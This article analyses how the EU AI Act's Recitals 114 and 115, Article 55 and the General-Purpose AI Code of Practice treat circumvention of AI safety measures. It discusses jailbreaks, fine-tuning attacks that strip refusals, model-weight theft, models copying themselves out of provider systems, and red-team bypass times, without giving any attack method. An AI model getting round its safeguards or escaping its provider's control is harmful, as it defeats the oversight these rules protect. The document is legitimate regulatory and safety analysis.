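# Circumvention of safety measures in Recitals 114 and 115 of the EU AI Act

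## What Recitals 114 and 115 say and what legal force they have

Recitals 114 and 115 are paragraphs in the preamble of the European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), a regulation. They explain why companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models have extra duties. The phrase "circumvention of safety measures" appears in Recital 115, as shown on the *Recital 115* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Recital 114 covers model evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave), continuous risk mitigation and, in general terms, adequate cybersecurity. It does not use the words "circumvention of safety measures" or "unauthorised access".

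The Act does not define "safety measures". In ordinary usage, the phrase covers whatever a provider does to stop a model from causing or assisting serious harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. Circumventing a safety measure means getting round it so that it no longer works, with or without breaking into a computer system. One common method is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safety measures should prevent. Lawyers can dispute whether protection against jailbreaks counts as "cybersecurity", and Recital 115 matters mainly because it treats circumvention as a cybersecurity issue.

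### The models and the four duties

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act set rules for AI systems according to their risk. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments) later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024.

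The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. Its provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time.

The extra duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces beside the article, requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread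 at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model. The European Commission's *Recital 110* adds examples, including help with chemical or biological weapons and offensive cyber capabilities. It also lists "the potential to remove guardrails" as one of the factors that influence systemic risk, so the Act mentions defeating safeguards outside the context of cybersecurity too.

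In practice, the amount of computation used to train a model decides most cases. The online summary *EU AI Act* gives the threshold as more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations. Under Recital 112, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's *Recital 112*, a model that meets the threshold is presumed to have systemic risk. Its provider should notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no such risk. The Commission can also designate other models, based on criteria such as their capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

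Under Article 55(1), providers of these models must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- (c) keep track of, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures;
- (d) ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

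These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Article 55 does not list threats or use the word "circumvention".

### The recitals sentence by sentence

The first of the three sentences in the European Commission's *Recital 114* introduces Article 55(1) as a whole. It states that providers should have additional obligations "aimed at identifying and mitigating those risks" and at ensuring adequate cybersecurity, whether they offer the model on its own or embed it in an AI system or a product.

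The second sentence of Recital 114 corresponds to duty (a). It says providers should perform the necessary evaluations, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", including adversarial testing by internal teams or independent outside testers, "as appropriate". Article 55(1)(a) mentions neither the timing nor outside testers, but it does call for protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", a standard the recital lacks. This sentence is the part of Recital 114 that comes closest to circumvention, since people who attack a model in order to test it often try to get round its safety measures. The third sentence, which corresponds to duty (b), moves from finding weaknesses to repairing them, and says providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks". Its examples are risk-management policies, monitoring after release, measures throughout the model's lifecycle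 and cooperation along the value chain.

Recital 115 has five sentences. The first repeats duty (b). The second corresponds to duty (c). If a model causes a serious incident despite the provider's efforts to prevent it, the provider should keep track of the incident and report it "without undue delay" to the Commission and the national authorities. The article also requires the provider to document the incident, and it includes national authorities only "as appropriate". It refers to the AI Office instead of the Commission, but the Act treats a reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

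The remaining three sentences all concern duty (d). The third restates the duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and adds "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". The fourth, which contains the circumvention wording, lists what protection against systemic risks "associated with malicious use or attacks" should "duly consider": accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, and defence against cyberattacks, unauthorised access or theft.

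In that list, "defence against" governs only the last three items, so on a literal reading a provider has to defend against theft but only has to consider circumvention. This distinction should matter little, because the same reading would apply to accidental leakage, and nobody would suppose that a provider could note the danger of a leak and then do nothing about it.

The fifth sentence of Recital 115 says that protection "could be facilitated" by securing the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), algorithms, servers and data sets, such as through operational security, cybersecurity policies, technical solutions, and cyber and physical access controls. These measures are well suited to preventing theft, leaks and intrusion but poorly suited to preventing jailbreaks, because a person who types a jailbreak usually has permission to use the model and does not need to break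 into a server or obtain the weights.

Three phrases soften these sentences. "Should duly consider" means that the provider has to take the listed threats seriously when it designs its protection, but the phrase sets no required level of success. "Could be facilitated" marks the measures in sentence five as suggestions, so a provider can achieve adequate protection by other means without ignoring anything binding. "If appropriate" is ambiguous. It may qualify the words after it, in which case protection need not always cover the whole lifecycle. Or it may qualify "its physical infrastructure", just before it, which would make the protection of data centres optional. The second reading conflicts with Article 55(1)(d), which includes the physical infrastructure without qualification.

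### What a recital can do

EU law settles that conflict, because a recital ranks below an article. The European Court of Justice stated this rule in two judgments about cattle.

In *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), a German meat company had received EU aid for storing beef. The German agency reclaimed part of the money because some of the meat had gone into storage more than six days after slaughter, the limit in a general regulation. Several earlier aid programmes had extended the limit to ten days. The regulation for this programme had no article changing the limit, but its German version had a recital about the need to adapt that condition. The Court applied the six-day limit. It held that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". It also observed that no other language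 version of the regulation had the recital.

In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the European Court of Justice considered whether someone can use a recital to escape an article. Sweden had prosecuted three people over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed it regarded as carrying a genetic defect. A directive barred member states from restricting the semen of bulls that another member state had accepted after the prescribed tests. But one of its recitals mentioned the need to avoid "any impairment of the pedigree", and the Swedish court asked whether that passage permitted a national ban. The Court answered that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it to derogate from an act's provisions. It also found no real conflict, because the tests in the article were the directive's way of achieving what the recital described.

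The consequences for Recital 115 are fairly clear. A provider cannot breach a recital, so any finding against a provider must rest on Article 55 or another article. The recital's soft phrases about how providers might protect their models also cannot weaken Article 55. Providers "shall" ensure adequate protection, and this duty always covers the physical infrastructure.

Recital 115 can still help interpret Article 55(1)(d), which requires "adequate" cybersecurity protection without indicating the threats it must be adequate against. The recital's fourth sentence is the obvious place to look for those threats, so a regulator can cite its circumvention wording as evidence of what the legislature had in mind. Under *Casa Fleischhandels*, however, if the word "cybersecurity" in the article cannot be read to cover a given kind of circumvention, the recital cannot create a duty to protect against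 it.

### Where the wording came from

The cybersecurity duty was drafted before the list of threats. It appears, in nearly its final wording, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 28 November 2023 in which the Council's presidency prepared national governments for the last round of negotiations. Other provisions later changed. In the note, the compute threshold was 10²⁶, ten times the final figure. Evaluation was a duty for all general-purpose models, and adversarial testing appeared only in an annex on technical documentation.

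By 6 December, the threshold had fallen to 10²⁵ in the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The draft now required evaluation only for models with systemic risk and made adversarial testing a separate duty. It also contained the phrase about removing guardrails that is now in Recital 110, but it had no recital on what cybersecurity protection should take into account.

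The text that the Council of the European Union (2024) circulated seven weeks later, on 26 January 2024, contains the list. It has both recitals in nearly their final form, numbered 60q and 60r, and includes the phrase "circumvention of safety measures". The phrase therefore seems to have entered the draft during those seven weeks.

Part of the new recital recognisably follows the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary G7 code. AGORA (2023), an archive of AI governance documents, dates the code to 30 October 2023. Much of the vocabulary in its Action 6, which concerns security controls, reappears in the EU text.

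| Element | G7 code, Action 6 (October 2023) | Draft recital 60r (January 2024) | Recital 115 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets to secure | Model weights, algorithms, servers, datasets | The same four | The same four |
| Kind of solutions | "technical and institutional" | "technical and established" | "technical and established" |
| Yardstick | "relevant circumstances and the risks involved" | Same words | Same words |
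| Release without permission | "unsanctioned release" | "unsanctioned releases" | "unauthorised releases" |
| Unauthorised access | Present | Present | Present |
| Insider threats | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Accidental leakage, model theft | Absent | Present | Present |
| Circumvention of safety measures | Absent | Present | Present |

The overlap with the G7 code is too close to be a coincidence, especially in the last sentence of Recital 115. Recital 114 also pairs internal testing with independent external testing, as Action 1 of the code does, and its "accountability and governance processes" match Action 5. Neither recital cites the code, although Recital 110 refers to "international approaches" and its list of dangers closely follows Action 1, including a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

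Circumvention, by contrast, did not come from Action 6. The nearest wording in the G7 code is in Action 4, on information sharing, under which developers should tell one another about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The EU drafters may have taken the idea from there, but the texts do not show this. The G7 code treated circumvention as a subject for developers to share information about, whereas the EU text made it something to consider in cybersecurity protection. None of the drafts gives a reason for the change.

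The EU has amended the Act once since then, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appears not to have changed Article 55. The copy of Article 55 that artificialintelligenceact.eu carried in September 2026, after the amendments had taken effect, still has the four duties of 2024. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 55, and states that the obligations for general-purpose models continue to apply. However, the list is incomplete and omits, for instance, changes to Articles 17, 25 and 27.

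The amending regulation does add a binding rule on safety measures to the Act, in the new Article 5(1a). Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Where such output is not a system's purpose but is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, the provider avoids the ban only by having "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent it. The word "circumvention" again appears only in a recital, Recital 12 of the amending regulation, which lists it among the kinds of misuse that providers have to correct and gives refusal training and content filters as examples of suitable measures. The prohibition covers AI systems and those two kinds of material, and it adds nothing to the duties in Article 55.

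## Whether resisting circumvention is a cybersecurity duty

Five of the six threats in Recital 115 are familiar security problems. The exception is circumvention of safety measures, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about which duty in Article 55(1) covers it.

### The six threats

The Act does not define any of the six. In ordinary usage they differ as follows.

| Threat | What happens | Example |
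|---|---|---|
| Accidental leakage | The model, or part of it, leaves the provider's control by mistake | An employee puts the weights on a server that anyone can reach |
| Unauthorised release | Someone makes the model available without the provider's permission | An employee with legitimate access publishes the weights |
| Circumvention of safety measures | Someone gets round a safeguard so that it no longer works | A user obtains an answer that the model should have refused to give |
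| Cyberattack | Someone attacks the provider's computer systems | An attacker puts the servers out of action |
| Unauthorised access | Someone uses a system, account or file without permission | An outsider logs in as somebody else |
| Model theft | Someone takes a copy of the model | An intruder copies the weights |

Several of these overlap. For example, theft usually involves unauthorised access, and a cyberattack is a common way to achieve both. Circumvention can accompany any of them but can also occur without them.

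*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that consisted essentially of a request to the model. The jailbreak required no leak, break-in or stolen weights. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards.

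The same paper reports an experiment in which small models generated 225 attacks on each of two larger ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A human reader found usable harmful content in 103 of GPT-4o's responses and in none of Claude's. Both models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the attackers needed only the ability to send text to a model.

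### The case for cybersecurity

Interpreters of EU law usually look at a provision's wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these methods to another part of the Code, together with the principle of *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect. The same methods can support placing the duty to resist circumvention under cybersecurity, under evaluation and risk mitigation, or under both.

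The argument for cybersecurity has four premises:

1. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and leaves the threats open.
2. Recital 115 includes circumvention of safety measures among the things that cybersecurity protection should consider.
3. A jailbreak circumvents a safety measure.
4. The word "cybersecurity" is broad enough to include protection against jailbreaks, so the recital clarifies the article without extending it.

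If all four hold, a provider whose model is too easy to jailbreak breaches duty (d).

The recital's phrase "circumvention of safety measures" probably includes jailbreaks. The sentence covers "malicious use" as well as attacks, and people can use a model maliciously without attacking a computer. If the phrase meant only getting past the controls that guard the model and the computers it runs on, it would add almost nothing to the list, because getting past the controls on a server is already unauthorised access. A provider might still argue for that narrower meaning, since the other five threats all concern control over the model or those computers.

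Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) take the broader view in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They read "circumvention of safety measures" as a reference to jailbreaking and place it under the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d). They also treat adversarial testing as part of that duty, which is harder to reconcile with the article because adversarial testing appears in Article 55(1)(a).

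*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a paper that translates the Act into tests for language models, also classes jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter. It cites Article 55(1)(d) for its tests of "Cyberattack Resilience", which use hand-written attack prompts and scenarios in which a model has to keep to a rule. It cites the adversarial testing in duty (a) for separate tests of whether changes such as misspellings or paraphrases alter a model's answers. This classification only modestly supports the cybersecurity reading, because the suite examines models in isolation from servers and accounts, which left attacks through prompts as the main cybersecurity threat it could measure.

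### Whether "cybersecurity" can include jailbreaks

The premise about the breadth of "cybersecurity" is the most doubtful of the four, because the AI Act does not define the word. The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) defines it as the activities needed to protect "network and information systems", their users and "other persons affected by cyber threats". A cyber threat is anything that could "damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely impact" those systems, their users and other persons. These definitions apply only for the purposes of that law, so they are at most guidance for the AI Act. They may also change, because the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes to repeal and replace that law.

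A hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and which customers use over the internet, is plausibly part of a network and information system. It is less clear whether a jailbreak has an adverse impact. The servers keep running and the person who typed the jailbreak gets what they wanted, so any harm falls on outsiders, who count as "other persons". But if harm to them were enough on its own, a flood would be a cyber threat, so the definition presumably also requires some connection to a computer system. A jailbreak arguably has one, because it makes the system produce output that its operator set it up to withhold. The words "otherwise adversely impact" can be read to include this effect, but that reading is not clearly required.

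The doubt applies to only some attacks that work through a model's inputs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of misuse of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Some people use their own agents for harmful ends, while others hijack someone else's. Hijacking easily fits the definition because it can harm the agent's user, for example by exposing passwords. It is harder to say whether the definition covers someone who jailbreaks a model in their own session.

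Article 15(5) of the AI Act is better evidence because it is part of the same law. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Their protections must include, where appropriate, measures against inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", known as adversarial examples. The official summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page counts adversarial examples among cyberattacks, although such summaries are not binding. Under the AI Act, therefore, an attack that consists only of an input can be a cybersecurity matter.

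There are reasons not to carry this over to Article 55 automatically. A paying customer who types a jailbreak is not obviously an "unauthorised third party", though one could reply that no provider authorises its customers to defeat its safeguards. The word "mistake" also fits jailbreaks awkwardly, because the standard adversarial example makes a model misread a picture, whereas a jailbroken model may give an accurate answer to a question it should have refused.

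Article 15 also names robustness separately from cybersecurity. Gardhouse and colleagues use "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working as intended while people try to bypass its safeguards, which nearly describes jailbreak resistance. If they are right, Article 15 may require jailbreak resistance as robustness rather than as cybersecurity. Article 55 has no separate robustness duty, so for general-purpose models the requirement would have to come from duties (a) and (b). As Riegler and colleagues point out, the Act gives no operational definition of "robust", so the boundary between robustness and cybersecurity is uncertain in any case.

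The two articles belong to separate sets of rules. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that a company that provides both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system owes both sets of duties. If another company builds the high-risk system, that company must meet the requirements for such systems. There is also no enforcement practice under Article 15 to draw on, because the article will apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

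In slides for a webinar with the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office (2025) described a high-risk system that is not cybersecure as "by definition, not safe" under the Act. This statement has a similar limit, because it makes cybersecurity part of safety without making every safety failure a cybersecurity failure.

The word can include jailbreaks, although neither law shows that it must. That is enough for the argument to succeed, because a recital may clarify an article whose wording allows that meaning.

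### The case for evaluation and risk mitigation

The rival argument starts from duties (a) and (b):

1. Duty (a) requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".
2. Adversarial testing of a model commonly includes attempts to defeat its safeguards.
3. Duty (b) requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's use, and misuse after a jailbreak is a kind of use.
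4. Recital 114 ties adversarial testing and continuous mitigation to systemic risk and mentions cybersecurity as a separate aim.

Duties (a) and (b) therefore cover jailbreak resistance, at least where a jailbreak could contribute to a systemic risk. This argument is stronger than the one for cybersecurity in that it rests mainly on the binding text of the article, and Recital 114 only confirms it.

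The argument is much weaker as a reason to exclude circumvention from duty (d). Excluding it requires assuming that each threat belongs to only one duty, and nothing in Article 55(1) supports that assumption. Recital 114 does not mention circumvention, so it can hardly outweigh Recital 115, which does. The measures in Recital 115 are poorly suited to stopping jailbreaks, but they are only suggestions, so their poor fit does not justify the exclusion either.

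Gardhouse and colleagues come closest to this position. They find that duties (a) and (b) "clearly extend to misuse", and discuss refusals and content filters as ways to mitigate it. They describe duty (d) as protection against unauthorised access, release or theft, citing Recitals 114 and 115, but leave out circumvention. The omission is weak evidence that they would exclude it, because the description comes from a passage about model theft and they do not argue that jailbreaks fall outside cybersecurity.

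### The case for both

It is also possible that all three duties apply. The duties in Article 55(1) are cumulative, so a provider must meet every one that covers a given problem. Duties (a) and (b) cover jailbreaks by their wording. Duty (d) covers them if "cybersecurity" is as broad as Recital 115 suggests. The recital links cybersecurity to systemic risk, since it describes cybersecurity protection "related to systemic risks".

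The duties require different things. A provider that tests its model thoroughly may still protect it badly or fail to document the tests. This weakens the objection that the duties duplicate each other, and that it would be disproportionate for a single jailbreak to put a provider in breach of several. A more serious objection is that this reading depends on the same broad meaning of "cybersecurity" as the argument for duty (d). If a court rejected that meaning, only duties (a) and (b) would remain.

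Even so, a reading in which all three duties apply fits the text best. It gives the circumvention wording in Recital 115 a purpose and does not require assuming that one duty excludes another.

Published commentary does little to settle the question, because few authors other than Nolte and colleagues discuss the phrase. *Attacking Your AI* (Berriman, 2024), a note for the law firm Lewis Silkin on the Act's cybersecurity obligations, covers Article 15. Another firm, Mishcon de Reya, reproduces Recital 115 alongside Article 55 in its online guide to the Act, as does the legal website Springlex. This placement links the recital to Article 55 but doesn't show which of the article's four duties covers circumvention.

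### Four cases

The readings lead to different results only in some situations. The table shows which duty would require the provider to guard against each of four events. If circumvention falls under all three duties, the provider must meet every requirement in an event's row.

| Case | Threats | If circumvention falls only under (d) | If circumvention falls only under (a) and (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
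| A user's prompt defeats a refusal on a hosted model | Circumvention | (d) | (a) and (b) |
| A paying customer removes refusals through permitted fine-tuning | Circumvention | (d) | (a) and (b) |
| An outsider uses a stolen account | Unauthorised access, sometimes with circumvention | (d) | (d) for the access, (a) and (b) for any circumvention |
| A thief takes the weights and strips the safeguards | Model theft, usually with unauthorised access or a cyberattack, then circumvention | (d) | (d) for the theft, (a) and (b) for the loss of the safeguards |

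When the threat comes from a user's prompt, circumvention is the only threat, so the choice of reading decides whether duty (d) applies at all. Duty (b) has an advantage when no single prompt is clearly an attack. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that refusals and filters work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when harm builds up over a long sequence of actions. A provider assessing systemic risk under duty (b) has to consider this cumulative harm, whereas a security team might find no incident to investigate.

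**Permitted fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning here means further training on examples that the customer supplies. The customer has permission to use the service and may be using it as designed. Duty (d) covers this case only if adequate cybersecurity includes limiting what authorised customers do with tools they have paid for. That stretches the word "cybersecurity" further than the case of the prompt does. Duty (b) fits more easily, because the provider decides whether to offer fine-tuning and can treat the loss of refusals as a risk of offering it.

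Using a stolen account is unauthorised access, which falls under duty (d) on every reading. Whether it is also circumvention depends on what the account gives access to. If it gives access only to a model that is available to everyone, the outsider meets the same refusals as any other user and has not yet circumvented any safeguard in the model. But some providers restrict access to their most capable models. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a preview, for selected partners only, of a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Such a restriction is itself a safety measure, so an outsider who logged in with a partner's account would circumvent it.

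Anyone who obtains a model's weights can bypass the safeguards and run the model elsewhere, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. After a theft, the provider can no longer update the stolen copy, monitor its use or cut off the thief's access. Most of the useful protection therefore has to come before the theft, and duty (d) requires that protection on any reading. Duty (b) also requires the provider to assess theft as a possible source of systemic risk, which might lead it to look for safeguards that are hard to remove from the weights.

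### What depends on the choice

Under every reading, a provider must deal with jailbreaks that create systemic risks, but the choice of reading affects how a regulator would judge the provider's efforts. Duty (a) is mainly about conduct, and duty (b) requires mitigation but sets no explicit level, whereas duty (d) requires an "adequate level" of protection. Suppose a provider tests its model carefully, records the results and fixes what it finds, but users can still jailbreak the model easily. The provider has probably met duty (a) and could argue that it has met duty (b). Under duty (d), the regulator could ask more directly whether the remaining protection is good enough. "Adequate" is still vague, as is "appropriate", the Article 15 term that Nolte and colleagues compare it with.

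The choice may also affect which jailbreaks count. Duties (a) and (b) concern systemic risks, so a jailbreak that yields only harmless or freely available material matters little under them. The text of duty (d) has no such limit, although the circumvention wording in Recital 115 does. A bypass can succeed without producing anything dangerous. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an automated judge rated 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but the human check found no usable harmful content. After the June 2026 episode, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks on which a bypass scores zero if a publicly available tool would produce an equivalent result just as readily. A score of zero would be a good argument under duty (b), but a regulator could still treat the bypass as a sign of weak protection under duty (d).

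Intent also matters, because Recital 115 mentions circumvention in a sentence about "malicious use or attacks". A curious user may defeat a safeguard without meaning any harm, and an AI agent may get round one during an ordinary task. Such events fit the recital's description of cybersecurity poorly, but duty (b) applies to systemic risks from a model's development or use whether or not anyone acts maliciously.

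## How the Code of Practice treats circumvention

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is the fullest official guidance on Article 55. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, mentions circumvention several times, mostly in connection with whether a provider's safety mitigations work, but not in its commitment on cybersecurity.

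### Status and signatories

Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Signatories can rely on it under Article 55(2), and the Commission promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty than with other methods.

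The Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55(2) grants a presumption of conformity to providers that meet European harmonised standards, but not to those that follow a code of practice. In principle, therefore, the AI Office could accept that a signatory had carried out every measure in the Code and still find a breach of Article 55.

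In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few companies that provide models with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies it affects.

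Providers that have not signed the Code have the same four duties. Article 55(2) requires them to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. They therefore need their own argument that their model resists circumvention well enough. The AI Office will probably compare that argument with the Code, since it has no other official benchmark of similar detail.

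### How the Code divides the list in Recital 115

Recital 115 lists six threats in one sentence about cybersecurity. The Code puts circumvention of safety measures under Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, and the other five under Commitment 6, on security mitigations.

| Threat in Recital 115 | Where the Code deals with it |
|---|---|
| Accidental leakage | Commitment 6, because the glossary counts it among "insider threats" |
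| Unauthorised release | Commitment 6, by name |
| Circumvention of safety measures | Measure 5.1, as "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" |
| Cyberattack | Commitment 6, through the attackers that providers have to plan for |
| Unauthorised access | Commitment 6, by name |
| Model theft | Commitment 6, by name |

Commitment 6 repeats the wording of duty (d) and cites both recitals. Its stated aim is to keep the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft at an acceptable level. Neither the commitment nor its supporting appendix mentions jailbreaks.

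Measure 5.1 addresses circumvention by requiring signatories to implement safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release and distribute the model. Examples include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access in stages. Commitment 5 cites only Article 55(1) and Recital 114 as its legal basis, and Recital 114 does not contain the word "circumvention".

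This gives some support to the view that resisting jailbreaks belongs to risk mitigation rather than cybersecurity. The support is weak because both commitments cite Article 55(1) as a whole rather than one of its duties, and a voluntary code cannot narrow an article. The question is also less pressing for signatories, since they have promised to meet both commitments. In practice, the division still means that the Code is far more specific about theft than about jailbreaking.

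Commitment 6 requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The group already has substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks but starts with no access to the target.

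Appendix 4 lists measures for meeting the goal. Signatories must control access to their networks and buildings, encrypt unreleased weights, register every copy, and limit which people and software can access the weights. They must also vet employees, guard against models copying themselves out of the signatory's systems, and have their defences tested. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

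### Circumvention in the rest of the chapter

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory has to identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. The Code addresses circumvention at each of these stages.

Appendix 1.3.3 includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk, much as Recital 110 does. It lists poor infrastructure security and vulnerability to theft separately.

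Measure 4.1 requires signatories to include a safety margin, or allowance for error, when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to reflect, among other things, the chance of mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Suppose a signatory considers its model acceptable only because a filter blocks requests for help with pathogens. The signatory has to allow for the requests that get through. If the risk is too high with that allowance, the signatory cannot go ahead until it has reduced the risk, for example by restricting access.

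Tests of the mitigations supply much of the evidence for this decision. Appendix 3.3 requires evaluators to test them under adversarial pressure, and the tests should be broader and deeper the more the decision depends on the mitigations. Signatories have to use at least state-of-the-art techniques and consider:

- how far the mitigations work as planned;
- how far anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them;
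- how likely their effectiveness is to change.

Where appropriate, evaluators also need a version of the model with as few safety mitigations as possible, because testing it shows what an attacker could gain by defeating the mitigations. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The Code generally requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal teams, except when the model is similar to one already judged safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. This is stricter than Recital 114, which does not require outside testers.

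The results go into a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model reaches the market. Under Measure 7.3, the provider describes every safety mitigation, explains how each meets Measure 5.1 and sets out its limitations. It also compares the model's risks when the mitigations are in place with its risks at full capability. A provider that reports that its model refuses dangerous requests also has to explain why it expects the refusals to hold.

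Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. The examples include serious incidents and near misses. Events involving a similar model also count, so a bypass of a competitor's model may oblige a provider to reconsider its report.

### What "sufficiently robust" demands

Measure 5.1 doesn't set a success rate that a safeguard has to reach, but other parts of the Code somewhat narrow what counts as robust enough. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and the aim of Commitment 5 is to keep that risk acceptable. A safeguard is therefore robust enough if the risk that remains after some attacks succeed still meets the provider's acceptance criteria, including the safety margin.

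On this reading, how strong the safeguards must be depends on the model. A provider can accept weak refusals about biological weapons if its model couldn't give useful help with such weapons anyway. If refusals are all that stops a capable model from giving that help, they must be very strong. The method of release also matters, because a provider can repair the safeguards of a model it hosts but not those of a copy on someone else's computer.

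"Sufficiently robust" cannot mean unbreakable, since no provider could meet that standard. In December 2025 the UK government reported that its AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) likewise argues that developers cannot rule out jailbreaks but can make them as difficult as possible. Its recommendations concern US policy, but the technical point applies equally in Europe.

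It is hard to judge from a test result whether a model's risk is acceptable. The AI Security Institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Six hours may be a serious obstacle to an amateur but not to a criminal group. The figure also does not show how much the tips would have helped an attacker, which the Code's test of acceptable risk depends on.

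A high percentage can also be misleading. After a jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company added a new classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocked that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic dealt with the known problem, but much weaker evidence about techniques that nobody had yet discovered. Appendix 3.3 requires providers to consider future changes in effectiveness as well.

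Robustness also varies by subject. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's testing team described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful ones. The Code permits some unevenness, because its mitigations are directed at systemic risks. It requires every signatory to assess four of these:

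- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

A ten-minute bypass would be hard to defend if it gave substantial help with a cyberattack.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that the Code might shape expectations elsewhere. The praise is fair for the chapter's process requirements, which set out what a provider should test, document and report, but less convincing for Measure 5.1, which largely lets the provider set its own standard.

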